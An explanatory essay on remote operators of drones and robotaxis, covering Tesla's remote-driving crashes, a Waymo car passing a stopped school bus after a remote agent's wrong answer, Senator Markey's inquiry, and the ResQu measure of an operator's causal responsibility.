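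Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, point out that an aircraft type's cumulative accident rate generally falls as the type gains flight hours, so comparing a new drone with an established aircraft is misleading.

The Army's Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator that lands automatically, still had 12 accidents in 77,389 flight hours in 2017, or one every 6,449 hours. C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) attributes at least 11 of the Gray Eagle's 35 most serious accidents to engine problems and seven to lost links. Automatic landing very probably prevents some errors in manual landing, but we cannot tell how many from these data. A better test would compare accidents per landing for one type of aircraft before and after automatic landing was added, with the same crews and missions.

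## Robotaxis: remote driving at Tesla and remote advice at Waymo

General Atomics kept a pilot at the Predator B's controls throughout its patrols. A robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, has no remote operator until it needs help. It might stop at an unusual road closure, or at the end of a street where it cannot turn round, and request help from an employee in a control centre. At Tesla, that employee may drive the car remotely as a last resort. At Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, the employee answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software determines how the car uses the reply.

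SAE International, an engineering body, treats remote driving and remote assistance as different jobs in J3016, its standard on driving automation. J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote person provides to a vehicle in driverless operation, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In remote driving, the remote person steers, brakes and accelerates, as the newsletter Motorhead explains in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026). German law also gives the two roles different duties.

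Remote driving is manual control. Remote assistance resembles supervisory control, except that the helper does not monitor the vehicle. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the staff who assist Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers who advise human drivers. Waymo stressed in its reply that its agents respond to requests from cars and do not watch them for problems. If the software misreads a scene without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request, and no remote agent is responsible for noticing the error.

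### Remote driving at Tesla

Tesla has run robotaxis in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, at first with a safety monitor in each car. When a car or a passenger asks for help, remote staff can talk to the passenger, change the route, advise the car or make it creep a short way forwards or backwards. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, they may drive the car only after everything else has failed. They can take over at 2 mph or less, although another passage in the letter requires the car to be stationary first. Once they take over, the software limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency services or a Tesla employee to get there.

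The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, collects crash reports from companies that operate automated vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that Tesla had been the only company to withhold the description of every crash. Tesla released all 17 descriptions in May 2026. Most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault. In two crashes, a remote employee was driving.

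In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi stopped at the side of an Austin street and did not continue, so its safety monitor asked for help. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the monitor had minor injuries. In January 2026 another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. According to Tesla's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the remote driver took over once the car had stopped, drove straight ahead and scraped a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither car had passengers.

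Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes a third crash, in May 2026. A car had stopped on a dead-end street. While the remote driver was getting it out, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The damage was minor, and no one was injured.

By 24 November 2026, Motorhead had counted five crashes that happened during remote driving among Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025. The filings record them inconsistently.

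| Crash | Speed | Operator in the filing | Automated system in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence, Austin, July 2025 | 8 mph | Not marked as remote | "Verified engaged" |
| Barricade, Austin, January 2026 | 9 mph | Not marked as remote | "Verified engaged" |
| Stump, Houston, May 2026 | 2 mph | "Remote (Commercial / Test)" | "Verified engaged" |
| Two later crashes | – | Remote, by elimination | "Verified engaged" |

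The last row is an inference. Electrek found that the Houston report was the first of Tesla's 22 to list a remote operator in this field, and Motorhead found that two of the five reports did not list one. Unless Tesla has since revised a report, those two cover the Austin crashes, and the newest two list a remote operator.

Tesla listed the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crash reports, although a person was driving. A researcher who sorted crashes by that field would blame the software for the remote driver's mistakes. In the two Austin cases, only the written description shows that there was a remote driver, and Tesla kept those descriptions confidential for months.

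In the three crashes with published details, the software's original failure did no harm because it left the car standing still. The danger began when a person took over, as it did at Nogales. That person saw the scene through the car's cameras, decided where to go and steered. In Austin the safety monitor might have been able to intervene, but a car at 8 mph covers 3.6 metres a second, which leaves little time once it has turned towards a fence. Tesla lists its safeguards for remote driving as limits on speed and acceleration, and checks on the connection and the car's condition. The list does not mention automatic braking for obstacles.

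Tesla's reason for remote driving hardly applies to the Austin crashes, since a safety monitor was already in the car. It applies better to cars with nobody aboard, and Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, may need remote driving even more. It entered service in Austin on 3 September, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that it has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. An employee who reaches a stranded Cybercab therefore cannot get in and drive it away in the usual way.

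### How far a car travels during the delay

As with the delayed robot arms, a round-trip delay of d lets a car at speed v travel an extra v · d before it responds. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph.

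The full stopping distance is

s = v · (t + d) + v² / (2a)

where t is the driver's reaction time and a is the braking rate. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car at 10 mph needs 6.5 metres without delay and 7.8 metres with a delay of 300 milliseconds. At 30 mph the figures are about 31 and 35 metres.

Tesla's speed limit therefore keeps the effect of delay fairly small and greatly reduces the force of any impact. But remote drivers tend to work in tight places, where a car may be only 1.3 metres from the kerb. They could use the move-and-wait method that Ferrell's operators discovered, driving a metre or two and then stopping to look. On a dead-end street, the only drawback would be slower progress. The drivers in Austin were going 8 and 9 mph when they hit something, which suggests that they were steering continuously.

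Nobody can tell from the public record whether delay contributed to these crashes, because Tesla has not published its delay. Delay probably mattered little in Houston, because a car at 2 mph moves only 27 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, and a faster connection would not have revealed a stump hidden in the grass.

### The school bus in Austin

Waymo keeps about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. A car's request for advice goes to any free agent with the right training, who usually handles it in seconds and returns to the pool. The car continues to make its own decisions in the meantime, and Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. On 12 January 2026, however, one car waited for an agent's answer and acted on it.

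According to the NTSB's preliminary account, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped to pick up children at about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty eastbound Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three westbound cars then passed the bus.

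The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no collision.

The car's software made the first error, in perception. It recognised enough of the scene to stop the car but could not determine whether the scene included a school bus with active signals. The agent then misjudged the same scene. The NTSB has not revealed what the agent's screen showed, but the cars driving past may have made it look as if the signals were off. A slow connection is a less likely explanation, because Waymo's median one-way delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds and the bus's signals seem to have been on from before the question until after the car set off. Even a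 picture several seconds old would probably have shown them, unless its quality was too poor for the lights to be visible.

The question was ambiguous because it combined two questions. "Yes" means that the vehicle is a school bus and that its signals are active. "No" could mean that it is some other vehicle, or that it is a school bus with its signals off. With two separate questions, the software could have compared each answer with its own estimate. If it had classified the vehicle as a school bus with near certainty, an answer that it was not one would have been a reason to repeat the question. The question also did not state how the answer would affect the car, which "Should the car stay stopped for this bus?" would have made clear.

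The agent had to answer this without having followed the journey. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process, but Waymo agents see each scene without such preparation. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time could discourage an agent from taking another look, though there is no evidence that it did so here.

Finally, the car accepted the answer. How much an answer should change the software's estimate depends on how sure the software was beforehand and how often agents are wrong. Let p be its earlier estimate that the signals are active, and e the chance that an agent gives the wrong answer. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active anyway is

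p · e / (p · e + (1 − p) · (1 − e))

Suppose agents are wrong 2 per cent of the time. If the software's initial estimate that the signals were active was 50 per cent (p = 0.5), an agent's "No" leaves a 2 per cent chance that they are. If the initial estimate was 90 per cent, the chance is still about 16 per cent. Waiting takes a little time, whereas passing the bus could kill a child, so at 16 per cent the car should stay where it is. A second agent's "No" would reduce the chance to 0.4 per cent, provided the two agents' mistakes were independent, but two people looking at the same poor picture might well make the same mistake.

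These percentages are invented, and Waymo's letter does not explain how its software weighs an agent's answer. The letter does describe the software rejecting bad suggestions. In one example, a car's sensors detected a cyclist about to enter the path an agent had proposed, so the car waited before taking it. At the school bus, the car had requested help because its perception was uncertain, so it had less reliable information to check the answer against.

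### An earlier fault with the same result

Waymo cars had been passing school buses since the previous autumn, for a different reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this and no collisions. It finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, although they already had the update.

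In both cases, a car stopped for a school bus and then passed it. In the autumn, the software made the wrong decision, and the recall report does not mention remote agents. In January, a remote agent supplied the false information. A count of school-bus violations does not show their cause, and correcting the software fault would not necessarily prevent a remote agent's error.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. The district repeatedly asked Waymo to stop operating in the mornings and afternoons when children were using the buses. Waymo refused, according to safety engineer Phil Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Waymo's managers were therefore among those who could have prevented the January event, and they had weeks to decide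 rather than the seconds the agent had.

Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers about illegally passing school buses. Waymo has maintained that they were better. Human drivers are not a demanding standard, since they drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. But the Waymo car was already doing the right thing, and would have continued if it had ignored the remote advice or never requested it.

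### What investigators have concluded

The NTSB has established the order of events but has not determined a probable cause or blamed the agent, the question or the software. Its account is open to revision. Koopman expects a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in early 2026. The report will probably contain recommendations, which are not binding because the NTSB is not a regulator. The investigation was still open in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

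NHTSA, which can require recalls, opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the software update. NHTSA will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not yet found that the update failed. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behavior around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. NHTSA also has not announced how many involved a remote agent, so it is unclear whether the mistaken answer in January was a rare error or one of many.

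Waymo insists that the car's software makes every driving decision, which would make the remote agent only a source of information. Yet an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain before returning to work. The rule is a reasonable safety measure, because someone who misread one school bus may misread another. But it would be incomplete as an account of who was responsible, since the agent did not write the question or decide how much weight the software would give the answer.

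### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey asked the seven companies 14 questions, including who may drive, where the staff work, what licences they hold and how often they intervene. His office published its report on 31 March 2026. The table combines the report with the companies' letters. Delays are one-way, in milliseconds.

| Company | May remote staff drive? | Delay | Driving licence |
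|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | US |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140, worst case 500 | US |
| Motional | No | 300 from the car, 80 to it | US, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | No | 200 | US |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not given | US, for at least 3 years |
| Waymo | No | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | US or Philippine |
| Zoox | No | Worst case 333 | Required |

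Tesla is the only company whose remote staff drive cars in service. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a car remotely. If a car stops in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to creep off the road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. In February 2026, Waymo wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Zoox wrote that their staff cannot drive the vehicles. Nuro made the slightly weaker statement that its staff do not.

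Delay matters most at Tesla, which supplied no delay figures, because its remote drivers need a current picture to steer by. Markey's report points out that Waymo's delay from the Philippines is two-thirds longer than from the United States, but the difference is a tenth of a second each way, and a Waymo agent takes seconds to read a scene and reply. The report also acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. The 300-millisecond figure applies to remote driving, and the report does not make clear whether it covers one direction or both, so it is a poor standard for the one-way delays in the table.

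Markey's argument about cars that cannot wait for help is stronger. The companies reply that a car without help goes into a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over. This assumes that the car can find a safe place to stop without advice. A car that stops in a lane of fast traffic is still in danger, and Waymo's unused tool suggests that the company has considered such cases.

Waymo was the exception on licences, as about half its agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine licence, although they are also trained in US road rules. Markey's office regards this arrangement as an unprecedented risk and asks whether the agent in the school-bus case held a US licence. That agent was in Michigan, so the case does little to support concerns about foreign staff. Someone with a US licence should know what a stop arm means, and the agent probably failed to recognise it.

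All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo argued that the number of requests would mislead, because most resolve themselves before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to a bare count, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which would have met the objection. Waymo's other figures set only a loose upper limit on the rate. Seventy agents working around the clock provide about 42 million seconds a week, and the cars drive 4 million miles in that time, so agents have at most about 10 seconds for each mile. If a request takes 10 seconds, they could be handling anywhere from almost none to one per mile.

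Tesla's reply also left out the question asking it to describe any crash to which remote staff had contributed. When Tesla wrote to Markey on 26 March, the fence and barricade crashes had already happened, but their descriptions were still confidential. Motional said it had had no such crash or near miss.

### Do the cars reject unsafe advice?

Six of the seven companies in Markey's report made some version of the claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox's was among the firmest, stating that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Tesla's letter describes only the limits on what remote staff can do and does not promise that its software will reject a bad instruction, so the report is too broad in attributing the claim to every company. According to the report, the school-bus event casts doubt on the claim.

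The claim can mean two things. In the narrow sense, the car will not follow advice into something its sensors can detect, such as a cyclist or a wall. The events in Austin don't contradict this. Waymo argued in the recall report that a car passing a school bus can still detect and avoid people, which was presumably also true in January.

In the wider sense, the promise is that the car will not do anything dangerous because of bad advice, and the Austin event is a clear counterexample. The law requires drivers to wait for a stopped school bus because a child may run out from behind it too late for anyone to brake. Waymo acknowledged in the recall report that passing one may carry a higher risk of collision than staying put. A car can therefore follow unsafe advice even when its path is clear, though one event does not show how often this happens.

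In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance. The auditors looked at training and daily operations, and checked whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The audit is useful evidence on who controls the car, but it does not show how often agents give wrong answers or how often the software rejects them.

### Why nobody can yet say which mode is safer

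Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. A remote driver who frees a car without hitting anything produces no crash report, so these reports can't be used to calculate how often Tesla's remote drivers crash.

Tesla's remote-driving crash rate is unknown because its remote mileage is missing. Motorhead reports that Tesla's driverless fleet covered nearly 2 million miles up to September 2026, and that three of the five remote-driving crashes happened after the company began removing safety monitors. If remote staff drove one in a thousand of those miles, they covered about 2,000 miles and crashed about once every 670 miles; if they drove one in a hundred, they crashed about once every 6,700. Even with an exact mileage, the crash rate would be very uncertain, because chance can greatly affect a count as small as three.

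The other companies' records are no easier to interpret. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, but these companies do not use remote driving, so the finding does not show whether their methods are safe. A better comparison would look for crashes that followed bad advice, though it would still miss the school-bus event, which was not a crash. That event came to light because Austin's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arms. Wrong advice at an ordinary junction might never become public.

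Remote driving and remote advice are also used for different tasks. Tesla's remote drivers take over cars that have failed to get out by any other means, often in awkward places, while Waymo's agents also handle simple requests such as checking whether a car is clean. Remote driving could therefore have more crashes per session just because the situations are harder. Mistakes can also differ in how much harm they cause. A remote driver at Tesla cannot exceed 10 mph, but a Waymo car that accepts a wrong answer returns to normal driving, on a street where the limit may be 35 mph. A car has about 12 times as much kinetic energy at 35 mph as at 10 mph.

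For remote advice, the chance of harm from one request is a product:

chance of harm = P(wrong answer) × P(car accepts it) × P(harm follows)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the car accepts one wrong answer in ten, and one accepted error in a thousand injures someone, there is one injury per 10 million requests. If the car accepts every wrong answer, there are ten injuries per 10 million requests. The Austin event shows only that some answers are wrong and that the car accepts some of those.

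To compare the modes, NHTSA would need a record of every remote session, including the uneventful ones. Each record would need to include the reason for the request, the delay, what the person saw and entered, what the car did, and any collision, near miss or traffic violation that followed. NHTSA would also need to know what happens to stranded cars that get no remote help, since waiting in the road for a technician is also dangerous. US companies have to report little of this. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) complained that the shortage of data makes the regulator's work difficult.

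Analysts could then compare similar situations, such as cars stuck on dead-end streets. If one mode led to a crash in 1 session out of 1,000 and the other in 1 out of 2,000, analysts would need about 47,000 sessions of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

A closed-track trial could give an earlier answer. Researchers could strand the same car in the same places, randomly assign each case to a remote driver or an adviser, and count errors instead of waiting for crashes. They could also deliberately give the car wrong advice and measure how often it does not follow it. However, as in the laboratory tests of failing automation, the participants would expect trouble.

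## Measuring how much an operator contributes to an outcome

A record of every remote session would show how often a remote agent's answer changes what a robotaxi does. Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, devised the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model, which turns records like these into a single score for an operator's causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to what happens. The score is 0 if the machine completely determines the action and 1 if the machine has no influence on it. Their first example was a weapon that identifies targets while a person approves or stops the attack, but the same calculation works for a robot arm.

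### Uncertainty as a measure of contribution

The model relies on entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who bets on heads will usually be right, and a two-headed coin has none. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

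H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

where Σ means adding up over all the values. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

The operator's score is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action the system finally carries out, such as closing the gripper, not any harm that follows. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's m measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The denominator is the total uncertainty about the final action. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains when the machine's measurements, analysis and selected action are all known. The model attributes all of this remaining uncertainty to the operator.

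If the machine only makes a recommendation Y and the operator has the final say, the formula shrinks to

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Suppose a robot arm's software recommends "stop" or "go" before each lift, equally often. For an operator who always follows it, the recommendation settles the action, so H(Z | Y) is 0 and so is the score. A second operator reverses 10 per cent of the "stops" and 10 per cent of the "goes". The arm still stops half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the action with 90 per cent confidence, which leaves

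H(Z | Y) = −0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The second operator therefore scores 0.47 / 1 = 0.47.

| Recommendations the operator reverses | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |
| All | 0 |

The formula measures how independent the operator's actions are of the machine, which usually, but not always, matches the difference the operator makes. In the last row, an operator who always does the opposite of what the software recommends changes every action but scores 0, because the recommendation still predicts the action perfectly. The score is not the share of decisions that the operator changed, so a jury that wanted to divide damages by percentage could not simply copy it.

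### Would rolling a die count as responsibility?

The formula doesn't account for why an operator reverses a recommendation. Suppose the software is right 90 per cent of the time, and equally reliable for "stop" and "go". One operator spots every wrong recommendation and reverses only those. Another rolls a ten-sided die each time and reverses the recommendation on a 1. Both score 0.47, although the first gets every lift right and the second gets only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent right, which is worse than the software alone.

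This is defensible as a measure of causal responsibility, since the die-roller's reversals do change what the arm does. Counting randomness from other sources is harder to defend. If a faulty button reversed one command in ten, an obedient operator would also score 0.47. Douer and Meyer rule this out by assuming that the system contains no internal noise. A real robot may not satisfy this assumption, as in the case of the surgical instrument that stuck, jumped forward and punctured an artery.

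The model's predictions assume a rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is and departs from its advice only with good reason. This assumption excludes an operator who chooses by rolling a die. The predicted score therefore reflects useful judgment, though a score calculated from the behavior of real people may not.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added a second measure, for a single past event, that does separate the two operators. It compares the action the person chose with the best one available:

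reasonability = e^(U_chosen − U_best)

Each U is an action's expected payoff, given everything the operator knew at the time. The best action scores 1, and much worse ones score close to 0. If a correct action earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, the expected payoff is 8 for following advice that is 90 per cent reliable and −8 for reversing it. The die-roller's reversal therefore scores e^(−16), which is practically zero. An operator who reversed the same advice after seeing a crack in the container could score 1.

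A reasonable action can still turn out badly. In the paper's example, an alarm alone would justify a 72 per cent belief that a danger is real, but the operator has also seen strong evidence that it is not, and together they put the chance at 8 per cent. The operator dismisses the alarm and the danger proves real, but the decision still scores 1. By a further measure, the operator supplied 79 per cent of the information behind the decision.

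### What the model predicts

To predict a score before anyone has used a system, Douer and Meyer need to know how well the person and the machine can each distinguish two things, such as a target and a harmless object. They express this as a sensitivity, d′, which is the number of standard deviations between the average readings for the two things. With a neutral threshold, a d′ of 1 gives 69 per cent correct answers and a d′ of 2.3 gives 87 per cent. They also assume that the person and the machine use unrelated features, weigh possible mistakes the same way and do not change over time.

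The operator's score falls as the machine improves and rises as the operator improves. In the main example, it is below 0.2 once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and close to 0 at three times. If the two are equally good, the score is between 0.4 and 0.6. If they are equally poor, it is between 0.6 and 0.8, because a poor machine's advice adds little. An operator who worries about a different mistake than the designers did should also rely less on the machine, so the score rises even if the machine is much more sensitive.

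Because the model leaves out time, it gives the same score to a weapon that fires only if the operator approves (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) and one that fires unless the operator objects (level 6). This is questionable because a moment of inattention can keep the first weapon from firing but let the second fire. Equal scores are justified only if the operator always decides in time.

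### A control room where the operator adds nothing

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. A sensor in each of 30 milk containers reports when the container is empty, and the control-room operator then presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit makes a sensor report "empty" when the container still holds milk. Pressing the button then ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. The operator can climb up and look first, but this takes 15 minutes and wastes 750 shekels if the container is empty.

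Each container runs out 4.8 times a day, so only about one alert in 3,900 is false. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether a container was empty. Suppose an alert arrives and the operator believes that the container still has milk in it. False alerts are so rare that the chance of this is still only about 0.2 per cent. The expected costs are

- press the button: 0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels
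- check first: 0.99775 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels

A rational operator therefore presses the button every time. The alert completely determines the action, and the score is 0. With these figures, checking would be worthwhile only for an operator whose memory was right more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

Five employees then judged an imaginary case in which an operator flushed a container that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. The one control-room operator in the group assigned the imaginary operator little responsibility, while the other four assigned all or nearly all of it. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, but the supervisor's reason is still worth considering because it raises an option the calculation omits, which is that the operator could have called and asked.

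The factory's figures do not support requiring a call before every flush. Stopping a false alert saves 5,040 shekels, but only one alert in 3,900 is false, so each call would save an average of 1.3 shekels. Since a delay costs 50 shekels a minute, the call would have to take less than two seconds to be worthwhile. Software could do the same check at no cost per alert by comparing each alert with the time of the last filling, but only management could have it installed.

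The factory example also shows a weakness in the reasonability measure, which is that the score depends on the unit of money. If an operator doubts an alert and climbs up to check, that action is 737 shekels worse than the best one, so it scores e^(−737), which is effectively zero. If the analyst counts in thousands of shekels, the same action scores e^(−0.737), or 0.48. An investigator would have to justify the choice of unit for the score to be meaningful.

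### Measured and perceived responsibility

People do not always use a machine as a rational operator would. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model's predictions in two laboratory experiments.

In the first, 60 students played quality inspectors. They had to accept each rectangle they saw as intact or reject it as defective. Defective ones were taller on average, but the heights overlapped. An automatic aid also classified each rectangle and showed the result as a red or green light. Students earned a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. For half of the students, the heights overlapped so much that even perfect judgment without the aid would have been right only 69 per cent of the time. For the other half, the figure was 87 per cent.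 Each student judged 100 items with a weak aid and 100 with a strong one, and the first 50 with each aid were mainly practice. Afterwards they rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student's best accuracy alone | Aid's accuracy | Predicted score | Measured score | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
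| 87% | 87% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly close except in the second row, where students who saw poorly had a strong aid. If these students overrode red and green lights equally often, a score of 0.12 would mean overriding the aid about once in 60 items, and 0.46 about once in 10. The students and the aid together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so the students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability. Much of their extra "responsibility" was therefore error, a milder form of the die-roller's problem.

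The second experiment gave 30 students with the poorer view two aids of equal sensitivity. One had a neutral threshold. The other showed red on even slight evidence of a defect, so it caught 99.6 per cent of the defective items but also flagged 65 per cent of the intact ones. The model predicted a score of 0.12 with the neutral aid and 0.73 with the oversensitive one, while the students' actual scores were 0.43 and 0.85. The students relied less on the oversensitive aid, which was correct under the model, but they again relied too little on the neutral one.

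Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.98. This shows that the two sets of scores rose and fell together, but not that they were close in value. A designer who used the prediction of 0.12 would have expected the students to follow the aid far more closely than they did.

The students' ratings of their own contribution also had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured scores. But their opinion of the aid's quality explained their ratings better than their actual contribution did. An operator who works with an impressive machine might therefore feel less responsible than the records justify.

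Douer and colleagues write that the laboratory students, like the factory's managers, assigned more responsibility to other people than to themselves. But the laboratory paper reports that the two ratings were similar. That comparison used rescaled ratings, which can hide an overall difference, and the questions were worded differently, so the experiment cannot establish whether the students rated others as more responsible.

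Most of these students were young engineers who learned at once whether each answer was right. Calculating a score for real operators requires records of what the machine recommended and what happened next, and the robotaxi companies have not disclosed theirs.

### A rival measure based on what each party should have done

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to methods that assign the most blame to whoever contributes the most, because that person may have done the work well. They consider software that makes the easy decisions itself and passes the uncertain ones to a person. When a mistake occurs, they ask whether the person would have made the same mistake if the software had left every decision to them.

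Under this approach, if the person would have decided correctly, the software and whoever designed the rule for when it asks for help are responsible. If the person would have made the same mistake, responsibility depends on whether the software asked for help. The person is responsible if it did. Otherwise, the software and the rule's designer are responsible, even though asking would have changed nothing, because software should always consider whether a person could help.

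The method can therefore hold a designer to a standard that a purely causal score leaves out. The designer's share is the one with practical consequences, since software cannot pay compensation or lose a job. The method is less convincing when the software's question is bad. In the Austin school bus case, the car did request help, so applying the method strictly would attribute the mistake to the agent alone and ignore the ambiguous wording of the request.

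### The responsibility gap

A low score shows that the operator contributed little, but not who is responsible instead. Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it may be nobody. We traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But if the machine keeps learning, neither can predict its behavior, so he argues that neither can fairly be held morally responsible or liable for it. In his view, society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

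The ResQu model does not close the responsibility gap either. If an operator scores 0.12, the other 0.88 belongs to the machine's measurements and choices. The formula does not divide that share among the people who built, bought or maintained the machine.

A low score also does not show that a gap exists, because the score depends on whether the operator's choices were independent of the machine's behavior, while Matthias's argument depends on whether anyone could predict that behavior. The sensors in the cheese factory did not learn, and the staff knew how and how often they failed. The operator scored 0, but the managers could foresee the losses and could have paid for better sensors. Conversely, an operator working with an unpredictable learning machine might score close to 1 by ignoring its advice.

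Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, doubts that the gap is as wide as Matthias suggests. He argues that today's automated cars and military robots do not act independently, because people initiate, supervise and manage what they do. This is a good reply for managers and designers, but a weaker one for an operator who supervises in name only. The ResQu score can help to identify such operators.

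### Meaningful human control

The debate about autonomous weapons led to a demand that people keep "meaningful human control" over them. The word "meaningful" matters because, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out, involving a person does not make that person effective, especially if the machine works much faster than people can. Douer and Meyer cite the case of someone in an isolated room who presses a button to authorise an attack whenever a light comes on. This person takes part in every attack but has no information of their own, so the score is 0.

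They propose the score as a measure of meaningful control because they assume such control requires some causal responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) instead define it by two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons in the situation. "Tracing" requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system has a proper moral understanding of what it does. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control in this sense depends mainly on agreement between the system's behavior and people's reasons, and less on a causal link between controller and machine.

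The two accounts can give opposite results. The die-roller scores 0.47, but the reversals respond to no reason. If an automatic brake stops a robot arm whenever a worker comes near, the operator scores 0. The brake could still satisfy both conditions, because it responds to the right reason and its designer understands why. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is therefore the better definition of control by people in general. A low ResQu score shows only that this particular operator does not provide that control.

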